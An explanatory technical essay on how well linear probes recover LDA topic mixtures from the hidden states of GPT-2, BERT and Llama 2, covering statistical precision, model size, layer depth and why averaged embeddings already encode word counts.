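With 20 topics, the untrained model's accuracy is 31 points higher on WikiText-103 than on 20 Newsgroups, compared with 25 points for the trained GPT-2. Much of the difference between the collections must therefore come from the documents and their LDA targets, not from GPT-2 having learned more about the subjects Wikipedia covers.

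These scores are hard to compare with the best possible ones. LDA's accuracy on the artificial documents showed how well the topics could be recovered from 100 words, but on real text LDA supplies the targets, so it can't also provide the benchmark. A useful substitute would be to match up the topics from two LDA fits and measure how often the fits agree on a document's main topic. If they agreed on only 90% of Wikipedia articles, a probe with 87% accuracy would match LDA almost as often as a second LDA fit would.

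### Twenty topics or a hundred

GPT-2's accuracy falls by 19 points on the newsgroup posts and by 13 points on Wikipedia when the number of topics rises from 20 to 100. With 100 topics, LDA can divide a broad subject such as music into several narrower ones. A probe that chooses the wrong kind of music is then incorrect, but it might have been correct with 20 topics.

Total variation, however, improves slightly for GPT-2, from 0.211 to 0.192 on the posts and from 0.098 to 0.089 on the articles. The untrained model's total variation improves even more, so this doesn't mean that finer topics are easier to read from GPT-2. A more likely explanation is that the 100-topic mixtures vary less between documents, so even a prediction close to the average mixture is not far off. Total variation is useful for comparing models with the same K, but not for comparing different values of K.

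The two measures can also rank models differently. On WikiText-103 with 100 topics, Llama 2's probe identifies the largest topic slightly less often than BERT's (70.4% accuracy against 72.4%) but matches the whole topic mixture slightly better (total variation of 0.090 against 0.097, where lower is better). On 20 Newsgroups with 100 topics, GPT-2 is 3.7 points more accurate than BERT, but their total variations are almost equal, at 0.192 for GPT-2 and 0.191 for BERT. The advantage of the autoregressive models is therefore clearer in accuracy than in total variation.

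In the table, GPT-2 medium's total variation of 0.097 with 100 topics on WikiText-103 may be a misprint. It is noticeably worse than the figures for the smaller and larger GPT-2 models, even though GPT-2 medium matches GPT-2 large in L2 loss (0.025) and accuracy.

### The effect of model size

Llama 2 has 56 times as many parameters as the smallest GPT-2, but topics are barely easier to read from its last layer. With 20 topics, the probe's accuracy is 1.2 points higher for Llama 2 on the newsgroup posts and 0.6 points higher on Wikipedia. With 100 topics on Wikipedia, it is 3.5 points lower. Llama 2 can process an average WikiText-103 article in one pass, while GPT-2 can process less than a third of one, so a larger advantage on Wikipedia would not have been surprising.

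Model size seems to have a small effect on total variation. With 20 topics, total variation falls with each increase in model size between the smallest GPT-2 and Llama 2, from 0.211 to 0.206 on the posts (2%) and from 0.098 to 0.091 on Wikipedia (7%). With 100 topics, it does not clearly improve beyond GPT-2 large.

The three GPT-2 models give a cleaner comparison of model size because they share their training data and objective, whereas Llama 2 also had far more training text and a different vocabulary. GPT-2 large has six times as many parameters as the smallest model and is 0.3 to 1.8 points more accurate across the four settings. BERT-large has three times as many parameters as BERT, but it is more accurate in two settings and less accurate in the other two, and its total variation is never better.

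The small effect has at least two possible explanations. The smallest GPT-2 may already encode nearly all the topic information that a linear probe can match to LDA, and larger models' better text prediction could come mostly from grammar, facts and other details that have little to do with a document's broad subject. Alternatively, larger models may encode topics better than their scores indicate. Llama 2's probe has more than five times as many weights as GPT-2's to fit from the same number of documents, which may lower its scores. Training the probes on increasing numbers of documents would help distinguish these explanations. If Llama 2's lead grew with the number of documents, too little training data for its probe was probably lowering its scores.

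Llama 2-Chat's scores are close to Llama 2's. The largest difference is two points of accuracy, on Wikipedia with 20 topics. Further training for dialogue seems to have left the topic information about as easy to read as before.

### How precise the scores are

The newsgroup scores rest on 7,532 test posts, but the Wikipedia scores rest on only 60 articles. If a probe's true accuracy is *p* and the test set is a random sample of *n* documents, the standard error of the measured accuracy is

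√(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*).

For GPT-2 with 20 topics, the standard error is 0.6 percentage points on the posts and 4.4 points on the articles. Two standard errors either way is therefore about one point for the posts and nine for the articles. For Llama 2 with 100 topics on Wikipedia, two standard errors either way is about twelve points.

Zhang and colleagues report a ± figure with each score, but it doesn't cover the sampling error from using a small test set. GPT-2's 86.7% on Wikipedia comes with ±0.5 points, about a ninth of the standard error from having only 60 articles. The ± figures presumably describe the variation between runs with different LDA fits. Those runs share the same test articles, so their scores can agree closely and still all be too high or too low. On 20 Newsgroups, GPT-2's accuracy has a reported ±1.5 points, so the choice of LDA fit matters more there than the sampling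 of posts.

Comparisons between models are more precise than the scores themselves, because all the models are tested on the same documents and an unusually hard article is likely to lower every score. But one article changes a score by 1.7 points, so most of the gaps between trained models on WikiText-103 amount to one or two articles. With 20 topics, GPT-2 leads BERT by 1.8 points, or about one article, and GPT-2 large leads BERT by 3.6 points, or about two. Even if those two were the only articles on which GPT-2 large and BERT differed, two equally good models would have a 50% chance of a 2–0 split one way or the other.

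Zhang and colleagues describe the GPT-2 models' advantage over BERT on WikiText-103 as statistically significant and Llama 2's accuracy there as ambiguous. For accuracy, that significance can apply only to these 60 articles, not to Wikipedia articles in general. The losses may give somewhat firmer comparisons because they use the whole topic mixture and don't change in steps of one article, but they also come from only 60 articles.

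The gap between trained and untrained models is unlikely to be due to chance. With 20 topics on Wikipedia, GPT-2 is correct on about 52 of the 60 articles and the untrained model on about 35. In the least favourable case for GPT-2, the untrained model was right on all eight articles that GPT-2 got wrong, and GPT-2 was right on 25 that the untrained model got wrong. Two equally good models would produce a split as uneven as 25 to 8 only about once in 200 times.

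On 20 Newsgroups, GPT-2's 5.1-point lead over BERT corresponds to about 380 posts. The standard error of the difference would be about 0.8 points even if the two models' errors were unrelated, so the lead is very unlikely to be due to chance. The 1.2-point gap between GPT-2 and Llama 2 is about 90 posts and could be real or due to chance. The newsgroup results are much better evidence for comparing models than the Wikipedia results are.

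Zhang and colleagues tuned the probes by searching over learning rates from 0.00001 to 0.001, a wide range of penalties on the probe's weights, and the pooling methods. If they also used the test documents to choose these settings, the scores will be slightly too high, because the best result among several probes tested on 60 articles is partly due to chance. This would also raise the untrained model's scores, so it is unlikely to explain the main gap.

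### Topic accuracy and word prediction

A single score for whole documents does not show how topic information varies within them. In another experiment on 20 Newsgroups, Zhang and colleagues probed single hidden states at 100 positions, one at each percentile of a post's length. They trained a separate probe for each position and compared its accuracy with the language model's perplexity at that position. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts. A perplexity of 20 means that the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it had to choose among 20 equally likely tokens.

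Topic accuracy was higher at positions with lower perplexity, and the relationship was roughly linear. This fits the theory, under which a model that predicts the next word well should have a good estimate of the topic mixture. But position could produce the same pattern, because later in a post the model has more text, which helps it both predict words and identify topics. Zhang and colleagues therefore fitted a regression that controlled for each token's position and the document's overall perplexity, and the relationship remained statistically significant.

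This supports the theory more specifically than a high average score does, because it links topic information to how well the model predicts words in the same documents. But it is still a correlation. A passage full of words like "orbit" and "shuttle" may be easy both to continue and to classify, even if the model's predictions depend on nearby words and not on any estimate of the document's topics.

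## How does readable topic information change with depth?

In *Deep de Finetti*, Zhang and colleagues report in a single sentence, without scores, that earlier and later layers encode topic mixtures equally well. The abstract of their 2025 journal paper doesn't mention layers. No layer-by-layer topic scores are available for GPT-2, BERT or Llama 2, so the size of any difference between layers is unknown.

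Layers that seem to do "equally well" could still differ in accuracy, and how large a difference could go undetected depends on the test documents. If the errors at two layers were unrelated, two standard errors of the difference in GPT-2's accuracy with 20 topics would be about 1.6 points on the newsgroup posts and 12 points on the Wikipedia articles. Both figures would be smaller if the layers made some of the same errors, but 60 Wikipedia articles would still be too few to reliably detect a peak of a few points in the middle layers.

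The sentence does rule out a large rise with depth. Training improves the last layer of GPT-2 by 34 points on the newsgroup posts and 29 points on Wikipedia. If topic information rose gradually across the layers from the untrained level to the trained one, the early layers would score far below the last, and the results could not be called equal.

Other researchers have compared layers in more detail, though mostly in other models and with other targets. Some of their results are consistent with a flat profile, while others show a clear peak in the middle layers.

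### Topic clusters from the first and last layers

BERTopic, a popular program for finding the topics in a collection of documents, turns each document into a vector with a language model, groups documents whose vectors are close together, and lists the words most characteristic of each group. It doesn't use a probe. By default, the vector is the average of the last layer's hidden states. *Enhancing BERTopic with Intermediate Layer Representations* (Koterwa and Świtała, 2025) compares this default with 17 alternatives. The 18 settings combine three kinds of pooling with six choices of layer: the embedding layer, the second-to-last layer, the last layer and three combinations of layers.

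The language model was all-mpnet-base-v2, a bidirectional model further trained to give similar vectors to texts with similar meanings. Its inputs were short texts: 16,309 posts from 20 Newsgroups (48 words on average), 44,252 tweets by Donald Trump (16 words) and 50,422 passages from United Nations debates (68 words).

Koterwa and Świtała scored the topics mainly by coherence, which measures how often a topic's leading words occur together. For two words *a* and *b*, it is

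log[p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))] / −log p(a, b),

where p(a, b) is the probability that both appear in the same stretch of text. The score is 0 for words that occur independently and 1 for words that only ever occur together. If "storm" and "winds" each appear in 2% of texts and both appear in 1%, their score is 0.70. The table shows the average coherence over 15 runs, with between 10 and 50 topics. "First" means that the document's vector is the hidden state at the first position, which holds a special marker as in BERT.

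| Layer | Newsgroups, average | Newsgroups, first | UN debates, average | UN debates, first | Tweets, average | Tweets, first |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | 0.144 | 0.010 | 0.070 | −0.038 | 0.063 | −0.032 |
| Second-to-last | 0.109 | 0.056 | 0.039 | 0.016 | 0.066 | 0.039 |
| Last | 0.141 | 0.129 | 0.035 | 0.040 | 0.061 | 0.059 |

The same model on the same posts can show either a flat profile across layers or a steep rise, depending only on the pooling. With averaging, the embedding layer does at least as well as the last layer on all three collections. With the first position, coherence rises steeply towards the last layer, because the marker at that position has the same vector in every document until attention has combined it with other tokens. At the embedding layer, BERTopic is therefore clustering identical vectors, and its scores there reflect no information about the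 documents.

After stop words (common words such as "the" and "of") are removed, averaging still gives nearly equal scores for the embedding layer and the last layer on the newsgroup posts (0.163 and 0.164), and the embedding layer still leads on the UN debates (0.161 to 0.144). On the tweets, however, the last layer now leads by 0.067 to 0.046. Tweets are the shortest of the three kinds of text, so context may matter more for them.

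These results support Zhang and colleagues' finding, but only at the two ends of the network. Koterwa and Świtała didn't test any middle layer by itself, so their scores can't show whether the middle layers are better. Coherence also measures only the word lists, not how well BERTopic grouped the posts, so a group could have a coherent list even if many of its posts didn't belong there.

Koterwa and Świtała emphasise that, on every collection, at least one alternative beat the default. This is weak evidence against the last layer, because if all 18 settings were equally good, the default would come first only 1 time in 18 by chance.

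### What the later layers of BERT add

If topic information is about equally readable at every layer, the later layers must be adding something else. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher (2024), in *Topic Aware Probing*, tried to separate the two in BERT-base and RoBERTa-base. RoBERTa is a later model with BERT's design but without its second training task. The method, topic-aware probing, tests how well a probe trained on one topic works on others:

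1. Divide a set of labelled sentences into topics. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher used latent semantic indexing, an older method than LDA that also relies on which words occur together.
2. Train a probe for some task on four-fifths of the sentences from one topic.
3. Test it on the remaining fifth, which gives a "seen" score.
4. Test it on sentences from the other topics, which gives an "unseen" score.

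A large gap between the scores suggests that the probe relied on information specific to its training topic. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher repeated the procedure for each topic and for ten divisions of the sentences, with between 5 and 50 topics. They averaged the hidden states of each sentence and used a nonlinear probe with one hidden layer.

One task, bigram shift, was to detect whether two neighbouring words in a sentence had been swapped. Swapping them doesn't change which words the sentence contains, so topic shouldn't help. Another task was to tell whether an expression such as "blow the whistle" was idiomatic or literal. Topic should help here, since the literal meaning is more likely in an article about football.

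The scores below are areas under the ROC curve, which give the probability that the probe ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Random guessing gives 0.5. GloVe assigns each word one vector regardless of context, based on counts of which words occur near each other. Layers are numbered from 1 to 12.

| Vectors | Bigram shift, seen | Idioms, seen | Idioms, unseen | Idiom gap |
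|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.498 | 0.505 | 0.497 | 0.008 |
| GloVe | 0.509 | 0.775 | 0.657 | 0.118 |
| BERT, layer 1 | 0.533 | 0.790 | 0.692 | 0.098 |
| BERT, layer 3 | 0.862 | 0.815 | 0.701 | 0.114 |
| BERT, layer 8 | 0.944 | 0.861 | 0.771 | 0.090 |
| BERT, layer 12 | 0.922 | 0.841 | 0.729 | 0.113 |
| RoBERTa, layer 1 | 0.742 | 0.814 | 0.681 | 0.133 |
| RoBERTa, layer 10 | 0.939 | 0.893 | 0.788 | 0.105 |
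| RoBERTa, layer 12 | 0.929 | 0.877 | 0.752 | 0.125 |

In BERT, information about word order goes from almost unreadable at layer 1 to highly readable by layer 8. Idiom detection also improves, by 0.071 on seen topics and 0.080 on unseen ones. Because the improvement carries over fully to unseen topics, most of it probably comes from information that isn't specific to a topic. The gap between seen and unseen topics stays between 0.088 and 0.114 across all twelve layers, with no clear trend. The standard deviations of the gaps are about 0.11, so the small differences between layers are hard to interpret.

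This pattern is consistent with topic information being available early and staying roughly constant while other information accumulates. It also suggests why the last layers do worse on many tasks. From layer 8 to layer 12, BERT's idiom score falls by 0.020 on seen topics and by 0.043 on unseen ones, so the last layers seem to lose general information faster than topic-specific cues. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher attribute the late decline to these layers specialising in the models' training tasks.

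The similarity between BERT's first-layer scores and GloVe's does not establish their further conclusion that this layer mainly encodes topic. When hidden states have barely interacted, averaging them discards most information about word order, which is enough to explain the low score on bigram shift. A vector that lacks word order can still contain information other than topic. For example, a probe on GloVe vectors scores 0.928 at telling whether a sentence's main verb is in the past or present tense, which it can largely do from words such as "was" and "is".

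The seen–unseen gap has a similar problem. Of eight further tasks, GloVe's gap was largest for identifying whether a sentence's object is singular or plural (0.072) and identifying the tense (0.060), neither of which is about topic. A probe trained on sentences about music may learn that "songs" is plural without learning anything about "ships", so a gap can also come from a change of vocabulary. Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher acknowledge that in the idiom task, sentences with the same expression tend to fall into the same topic. Testing on an unseen topic therefore often means testing on unfamiliar expressions.

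In the eight further tasks, the best layer also varied widely by property and model. In BERT, it was the fourth for predicting a sentence's length, the sixth for the number of the object and the ninth for tense. In RoBERTa, it was the first, second and third, respectively, even though the two models have the same depth and width and were tested with the same sentences and probe. Knowing where one property peaks therefore doesn't help much in predicting where another property will peak, or where the same property will peak in another model.

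### Higher scores in the middle layers

The best-known evidence for a mid-depth peak comes from *Layer by Layer*, by Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025). They scored document vectors from every layer of several models on 32 English tasks from the Massive Text Embedding Benchmark (MTEB), a standard test of how useful such vectors are. The models included BERT, the autoregressive models Pythia and Llama 3, and Mamba, which processes text without attention.

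In nearly every task, an intermediate layer performed better than the last one. The average improvement ranged from 2 to 16 percentage points, and the best layer was often about halfway through the network. If topic information followed the same pattern, a probe on the last layer would underestimate how much of it the middle layers contain.

The number of tasks on which an intermediate layer scored highest can exaggerate the advantage of intermediate layers. If BERT-base's twelve transformer layers were equally good and differed only by chance, one of the first eleven would still score highest on about 92% of tasks. An average improvement of 16% is much harder to explain by chance, especially since the best layers are concentrated near the middle.

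The tasks themselves are mostly not about topics. The table groups them by what they require.

| Kind of task | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Classification | 10 | Emotions, toxic comments, product reviews, requests to a bank |
| Sentence similarity | 9 | Rating how close two sentences are in meaning |
| Clustering | 6 | Grouping arXiv papers, Reddit posts or newsgroup posts |
| Reranking | 4 | Finding duplicate questions |
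| Pair classification | 3 | Deciding whether two tweets match |

The six clustering tasks come closest to document topic, because their labels are subject areas or forums, and one of them uses 20 Newsgroups. Two of the classification tasks, which sort requests to a voice assistant by domain or scenario, are also fairly close. Skean and colleagues report layer profiles only for the average of all 32 tasks. If the six clustering tasks didn't improve at all in the middle layers, the other 26 would need to improve by 19.7% on average to produce an overall improvement of 16%. That is possible, so the average doesn't show whether performance on topic tasks peaks in the middle layers, or by how much.

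Skean and colleagues explain the peak as a balance between keeping useful information and discarding low-level detail. They measured how compressed a layer is by calculating the "prompt entropy" of each text from the eigenvalues of the matrix of similarities between the text's hidden states. Each eigenvalue shows how much the hidden states vary along one of a set of perpendicular directions. Dividing the eigenvalues by their sum gives proportions *p*ᵢ, and the entropy is −Σ *p*ᵢ log *p*ᵢ. It is 0 if all the variation lies along one direction and log 8, or about 2.08, if it is spread evenly over eight.

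In Pythia-410M, prompt entropy on WikiText-103 falls sharply in the middle layers. The drop is greater in larger Pythia models, up to the largest compared, which has one billion parameters. The drop develops during training, while the earliest layers change little after the initial phase.

Skean and colleagues found that entropy and several related measures correlate strongly with task scores across Pythia's layers. This correlation is consistent with their explanation but doesn't establish it, because any two quantities that change smoothly with depth can correlate. Prompt entropy measures differences between the tokens of one text, whereas clustering depends on differences between texts. Compression within a text could help clustering by making the average more representative of the text's tokens, but it could also remove details that distinguish one text from another.

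### Categories and relations in newer models

Research on newer models has found that the best depth depends on what the probe is trained to detect. In *Layer-Wise Category Structure in Large Language Models*, Bouwens trained 128 linear probes on the layers of four instruction-tuned models, using 215 prompts in 16 task categories. Some categories, such as spatial navigation and logical reasoning, became readable in earlier layers than others. The models also differed in their late layers. Probe accuracy dropped there in Mistral-7B, for example.

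These differences are uncertain because there are only about 13 prompts per category. Even if every prompt served as a test example, the measured accuracy for a category with a true accuracy of 80% would have a standard error of about 11 points. Task category also differs from topic. Two logic puzzles, one about trains and one about animals, belong to the same task category but would share little vocabulary, so LDA might give them very different topic mixtures.

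The LessWrong post *I have been poking around with LLMs, and I found some results* tests whether linear probes can read which objects belong in which scenes, which is closer to topic. People had rated how likely each object was to appear in each scene, on a scale from 1 to 4. The researcher gave Llama-3.2-3B short texts that named a scene and then an object, such as "In a kitchen, a kettle", and trained linear probes with a weight penalty to predict the rating from the model's hidden state at the object word. The predictions were best at about layer 11 of 28.

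Some rise from the embedding layer was inevitable in this experiment, because a linear probe can't read how well an object fits a scene until the model has combined the two words. At the embedding layer, the vector for "kettle" doesn't depend on the scene, so a probe can only predict the same rating for a kettle in every scene. Averaging the vectors of both words would not fully solve this, because a linear probe would then add a score for the kettle to a score for the scene. It could learn that kettles are common and that kitchens contain many things, but not that kettles belong in kitchens.

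The word embedder's scores on artificial documents showed that document topics don't require this step, so topics should be readable in earlier layers than relations between words.

### How both profiles can be right

A flat profile for LDA mixtures doesn't contradict a mid-depth peak on MTEB, because the experiments differ in at least five ways.

The LDA mixtures used as probing targets depend only on word counts, while human labels can depend on more. For example, a request to cancel a bank card and a complaint that the bank cancelled one use similar words, but a person might put them in different categories. A layer that combines words well therefore has a much larger advantage in predicting human labels than in predicting LDA mixtures. LDA's topics were also less coherent than BERTopic's on the newsgroup posts, scoring 0.058 compared with 0.141 for BERTopic's default in an earlier evaluation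 that Koterwa and Świtała cite.

A trained probe can detect topic information that clustering misses, because it can learn to ignore irrelevant variation. MTEB's clustering tasks use k-means, which groups vectors to minimise their squared distances from the centre of their group. Suppose four documents have vectors with two entries, 1 or −1 for topic and 10 or −10 for formatting, and each document has a different combination. Grouping them by topic gives a total squared distance of 400, while grouping them by formatting gives 4, so k-means groups them by formatting and puts one document from each topic in each group. A linear probe can give formatting a weight of zero and classify every document's topic correctly.

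Now suppose a middle layer shrinks the formatting entry to 0.5 or −0.5. Grouping by topic then gives a total of 1, while grouping by formatting still gives 4, so k-means groups by topic. Clustering would therefore show a large gain in the middle layer, but the linear probe, which uses the same hidden states, could not improve because it was already perfect.

This may also help explain peaks on MTEB's classification tasks. These tasks use a linear classifier, but it is typically trained on only a few examples per class. With so little data, it can't reliably learn which of several hundred entries to ignore. Zhang and colleagues' probe could learn this much more easily because it had over 11,000 training posts.

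Koterwa and Świtała's results show how a poor choice of pooling can create a rise in readable topic information with depth. The same would happen in GPT-2 if the probe used only the last token, which at the embedding layer might represent only a full stop. Averaging over all tokens includes every word even at the embedding layer, so it makes a flat profile more likely. Using the same pooling method at every layer can still favour some layers, because the best method may change with depth.

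**The penalty on the probe's weights.** Hidden states can be much longer vectors at some layers than at others. In GPT-2, each layer adds its output to what it received, and the vectors tend to grow. If one layer's vectors are *c* times as long as another's but otherwise identical, a probe can make the same predictions with weights *c* times smaller. A penalty λ‖*W*‖², proportional to the sum of the squared weights, then becomes

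λ‖*W*/*c*‖² = (λ/*c*²)‖*W*‖².

If one layer's vectors are ten times as long as another's, the penalty is effectively a hundred times weaker there. With the same λ at every layer, a probe could be too constrained at an early layer and free to overfit at a late one. The profile across layers would then partly reflect the length of the vectors. Tuning the penalty separately for each layer, or scaling the vectors at every layer to the same typical length, avoids this.

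Context should matter less for identifying the topic of a long document than of a short one. In the headline "Cold front stalls over France", "front" alone might suggest a war, and "cold" is only weak evidence for weather. The phrase "cold front" is clearly about weather, but a layer has to combine the two words to represent that. In a 3,500-word article, "rain", "winds" and "temperatures" would identify the topic without any need to interpret "front". The last layer's advantage on tweets once the stop words are removed is consistent with this explanation.

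MTEB's version of 20 Newsgroups uses only the subject lines of the posts, while Zhang and colleagues used the full posts. So the same model could show both a mid-depth peak on the subject lines and a flat profile on the full posts.

### How close each study comes to document topic

The studies differ most in what they measure. Only Zhang and colleagues tried to recover each document's topic mixture, and theirs is the only comparison of layers without published scores.

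| Study | What the layers were scored on | Result across depth | Relation to document topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | LDA topic mixture | Earlier and later layers equal | Direct, with topics as LDA defines them |
| Koterwa and Świtała | Coherence of topic words | First and last layers similar with averaging | Topics of a collection, not of single documents |
| Skean and colleagues | 32 tasks | Middle layers best on average | Direct for six clustering tasks, which have no separate layer scores |
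| Nedumpozhimana and Kelleher | Idioms, word order and grammar | Topic gap roughly flat, idiom scores peak at layers 8 to 10 | Indirect, through how well probes transfer between topics |
| Bouwens | 16 task categories | Varies by category and model | Kind of request, not subject |
| *I have been poking around with LLMs* | Fit between object and scene | Peak near layer 11 of 28 | Relation between two words |

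The two studies closest to measuring topics at different depths, by Zhang and colleagues and by Koterwa and Świtała, found little difference between early and late layers when the pooling gave each layer access to the whole text. The clear peaks come from tasks that mostly measure something other than topic. Probes for LDA mixtures in long documents are therefore more likely to perform about equally well at every layer, although a modest peak in the middle layers remains possible.

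A direct test would take little work, because the smallest GPT-2 has only 13 sets of hidden states, counting the embedding layer, and the newsgroup posts come with both LDA mixtures and the names of the groups they were posted to. A researcher could average the hidden states at each layer, tune a separate penalty for each probe, and predict both targets from the full posts and from the subject lines alone. If the target and the length of the text explain the disagreement, the LDA profile on full posts should be nearly flat, and a peak should be clearest for the group names on subject lines. If the LDA profile on full posts also peaked in the middle, the early and late layers could still be equal, but comparing only those layers would have missed the peak.

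## Why can topics be read from the earliest layers?

The average of a document's vectors at the embedding layer is a compressed record of how often each word occurs. LDA infers topics from those same counts, so a linear probe can recover much of the document's topic mixture before any transformer layer has run. This is the simplest explanation for why Zhang and colleagues found topics equally readable in earlier and later layers.

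### From average embeddings to word counts

Let E be GPT-2's table of token vectors, with one column for each token in its vocabulary and one row for each entry in a vector. If token *w* occurs c(*w*) times in a document of N tokens, the document's token vectors add up to Ec, where c lists all the counts. GPT-2 also adds a vector for each position, so the average at the embedding layer is

h = E(c/N) + p̄,

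where p̄ is the average of the first N position vectors. If every word is a single token, the entries of c/N are word frequencies. Shuffling the document changes neither term, so the average ignores word order just as LDA does. The formula is simpler for Llama 2, which handles position inside its attention layers and has no p̄. It is only approximate for BERT, which rescales each token's vector after adding the position.

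Substituting h into the probe's scores gives

Wh + b = (WE)(c/N) + Wp̄ + b.

The table WE holds one weight for each pair of topic and word. The log ratio of two topics' predicted shares is therefore a weighted sum of word frequencies, plus a term that doesn't depend on which words occur. This makes the probe a log-linear classifier of word counts, even though its input has only 768 numbers.

If every document had exactly one topic, this would be the right kind of classifier. Suppose topics A and B are equally common. LDA draws each word independently once the topic is known, so the probability of a document under A is the product of its words' probabilities under A. Dividing by the same product for B and taking logarithms gives

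log[p(A|document) / p(B|document)] = Σ c(*w*) log[p(*w*|A) / p(*w*|B)],

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. Each occurrence of a word adds a fixed amount of evidence for one topic or the other. If A were more common than B, the only change would be an added constant.

Take a vocabulary of three words and a document with "game" twice, "song" once and "the" three times.

| Word | Probability under A | Probability under B | Evidence per occurrence | Count | Total evidence |
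|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| game | 0.6 | 0.1 | ln 6 | 2 | 2 ln 6 |
| song | 0.1 | 0.6 | −ln 6 | 1 | −ln 6 |
| the | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0 | 3 | 0 |

The log-odds are ln 6, or about 1.79, so the odds are 6 to 1 and the probability of A is 6/7, or about 86%. A probe on the average embedding can reproduce these log-odds by giving "game" a weight of 6 ln 6, "song" a weight of −6 ln 6 and "the" a weight of zero. The factor of 6 before each logarithm compensates for dividing the counts by the document's length.

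### Where the calculation is only approximate

That factor is correct only for documents of six words. A twelve-word document with the same word proportions has log-odds of 2 ln 6, which makes A 97% probable, but the probe still gives 86% because the word frequencies haven't changed. GPT-2's position term depends on length, but a linear probe can only use it to add a length term to each topic's score, whereas the correct calculation multiplies the frequencies by the length. The error mostly affects the probe's confidence. When the topics are equally common, a longer document with the same proportions has the same most probable topic, so the error lowers top-topic accuracy less than it increases total variation.

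Real documents mix topics, which changes the calculation. In a long document with a share θ of topic A, the frequency of "game" is close to 0.1 + 0.5θ. The true share is therefore linear in the frequency, but the probe's softmax makes the log-odds of its predicted share linear in it instead. A probe that is exactly right for shares of 0.5 and 0.9 will output 0.75 when the true share is 0.7, and 0.94 when it is 0.99. Errors of about five percentage points are small enough to explain how the word embedder could come so close to LDA on artificial documents.

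The average also has far fewer dimensions than the vocabulary has words, so the probe can't choose every word's weight independently. If the word vectors were random, two of them would typically have a cosine similarity of about ±1/√768, or ±0.036. Giving "game" a weight would therefore also give every other word a small, arbitrary weight. Each of these unintended weights is negligible alone, but a long article contains hundreds of different words, and together their weights add noise to the topic scores.

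Similarity between word vectors can help a trained probe. If "game" and "league" have similar vectors, a probe that learns a weight for "game" gives "league" a similar one, even if "league" rarely occurs in the probe's training documents. How much this helps depends on how similar a language model's vectors are for words from the same topic.

### How training arranges words by topic

*How Do Transformers Learn Topic Structure* (Li, Li and Risteski, 2023) studies this question with mathematics and with measurements on pretrained models. Its theorems concern a one-layer transformer trained with a squared loss to fill in masked words. The transformer has no normalisation and no connection that adds a layer's input to its output. In the theorems' setting, every word belongs to exactly one topic, all words in a topic are equally likely, and documents are infinitely long, so word frequencies match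 their probabilities exactly.

The first theorem is about a model with uniform attention in which only the word vectors are trained. At the optimum, a word's vector has a higher average dot product with the vectors of words in its own topic than with those of words in any other topic. With BERT's masking rates, the difference is 1/(0.865*v*), where *v* is the number of words per topic, or about 0.12 for ten words per topic.

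The theorem doesn't guarantee that different words of the same topic have similar vectors, because the average for a word's own topic includes its dot product with itself. The theorem could also hold if each word's vector were similar only to itself. But that would take about as many dimensions as there are words. A model with 768 dimensions and 30,000 tokens has too few, so some words must share directions.

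In two further theorems, Li and colleagues fix the word vectors so that each word is equally similar to every other, and train attention instead. They split this training into two stages. In the first, attention stays uniform and the model learns only what each word contributes to the others. At the optimum, each visible word gives higher scores to words from its own topic than to all other words, so the sum over the document tallies its topics. In the second stage, the model learns how strongly each word attends to the others, and on average words attend more to words from the same topic. This second result holds in the limit where both the total number of topics and the number in each document are large.

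Together, the theorems imply that topic structure can be in the word vectors, in attention, or in both. Training doesn't have to put it in the embedding layer, because attention can encode it instead. Experiments are needed to determine whether real models encode topics in the embedding layer.

Li and colleagues fitted LDA with 100 topics to a sample of Wikipedia and kept each topic's most probable words. They divided the average cosine similarity between different words in the same topic by the average between words in different topics. They did the same with attention weights, after correcting for sentence length. A ratio of 1 means topic makes no difference. In the table, the ratio before the slash is for when each word could belong to only one topic, and the ratio after it is for when a word could belong to several.

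| Model | Share of vocabulary kept per topic | Word-vector similarity ratio | Attention ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.05% | 1.21 / 1.14 | 1.32 / 1.23 |
| BERT | 0.2% | 1.11 / 0.99 | 1.22 / 1.13 |
| RoBERTa | 0.05% | 6.44 / 4.39 | 1.40 / 1.19 |
| RoBERTa | 0.2% | 5.24 / 4.71 | 1.22 / 1.12 |
| BERT, random weights | 0.05% | 1.00 / 1.00 | 1.00 / 1.00 |

Training clearly creates topic structure in RoBERTa's word vectors. The effect is small in BERT's, and it disappears when the topics include more words and a word can belong to several topics.

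However, the ratio may understate how much topic information a probe can read from BERT. For the shortest word lists, words from the same topic had an average similarity of 0.468, so a ratio of 1.21 implies an average of about 0.39 for words from different topics. BERT's word vectors therefore seem to share a large component. This component raises both averages and pulls the ratio towards 1, but the probe's bias terms can cancel it because it adds the same amount to the probe's scores for every document. So RoBERTa's much higher ratio doesn't necessarily mean that a probe would recover topics better from its word vectors than from BERT's.

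Topics reflect which words occur together, so co-occurrence alone might explain the similarity. To check, Li and colleagues compared same-topic words with an equal number of the word pairs that co-occur most often. In BERT, the same-topic pairs had more similar vectors (0.468 compared with 0.316) but slightly lower attention weights. The greater similarity makes sense if words get similar vectors when they fit the same contexts. "Mozart" and "Schubert" can replace each other in many sentences, while "United" and "States" often appear together but are rarely interchangeable.

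Li and colleagues didn't measure GPT-2 or Llama 2. The word-count argument still applies to those models, but it is still unclear how far training has arranged their word vectors by topic.

### Reading the topic from one token

Reading topics from the earliest layers depends on averaging, because at the embedding layer the vector for a single token contains nothing about the rest of the document. In the example with three words, suppose a classifier is given one word drawn at random from a document about A. The word is "game" 60% of the time, which gives the right answer, and "the" 30% of the time, which leaves a 50% chance of being right, so the classifier's accuracy is 75%. A classifier that is given all six words of a document is right about 95% of the time.

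A probe on the last token can reach the higher figure only if attention brings the evidence from the other words to that position. One layer could be enough in principle, because if the last position attended equally to every token, it would receive an average of their vectors, much like the one that pooling computes outside the model. In practice, attention is uneven and may collect the evidence over several layers. A last-token probe should therefore improve with depth even where a probe on the averaged vectors doesn't.

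The 2026 evidence on this prediction is mixed. In *Rhetorical Questions in LLM Representations*, Yao, Anand and colleagues (2026) compared the two kinds of vector across the layers of Qwen3-32B and Llama-3.3-70B, using texts from Twitter (39 tokens on average) and Reddit (59). Their simplest probe measures how far a vector lies along the line between the average vectors for rhetorical and sincere questions. In early layers, both kinds of vector had an area under the ROC curve of about 0.60 to 0.65. In deeper layers, the last-token vector generally did better, at about 0.8.

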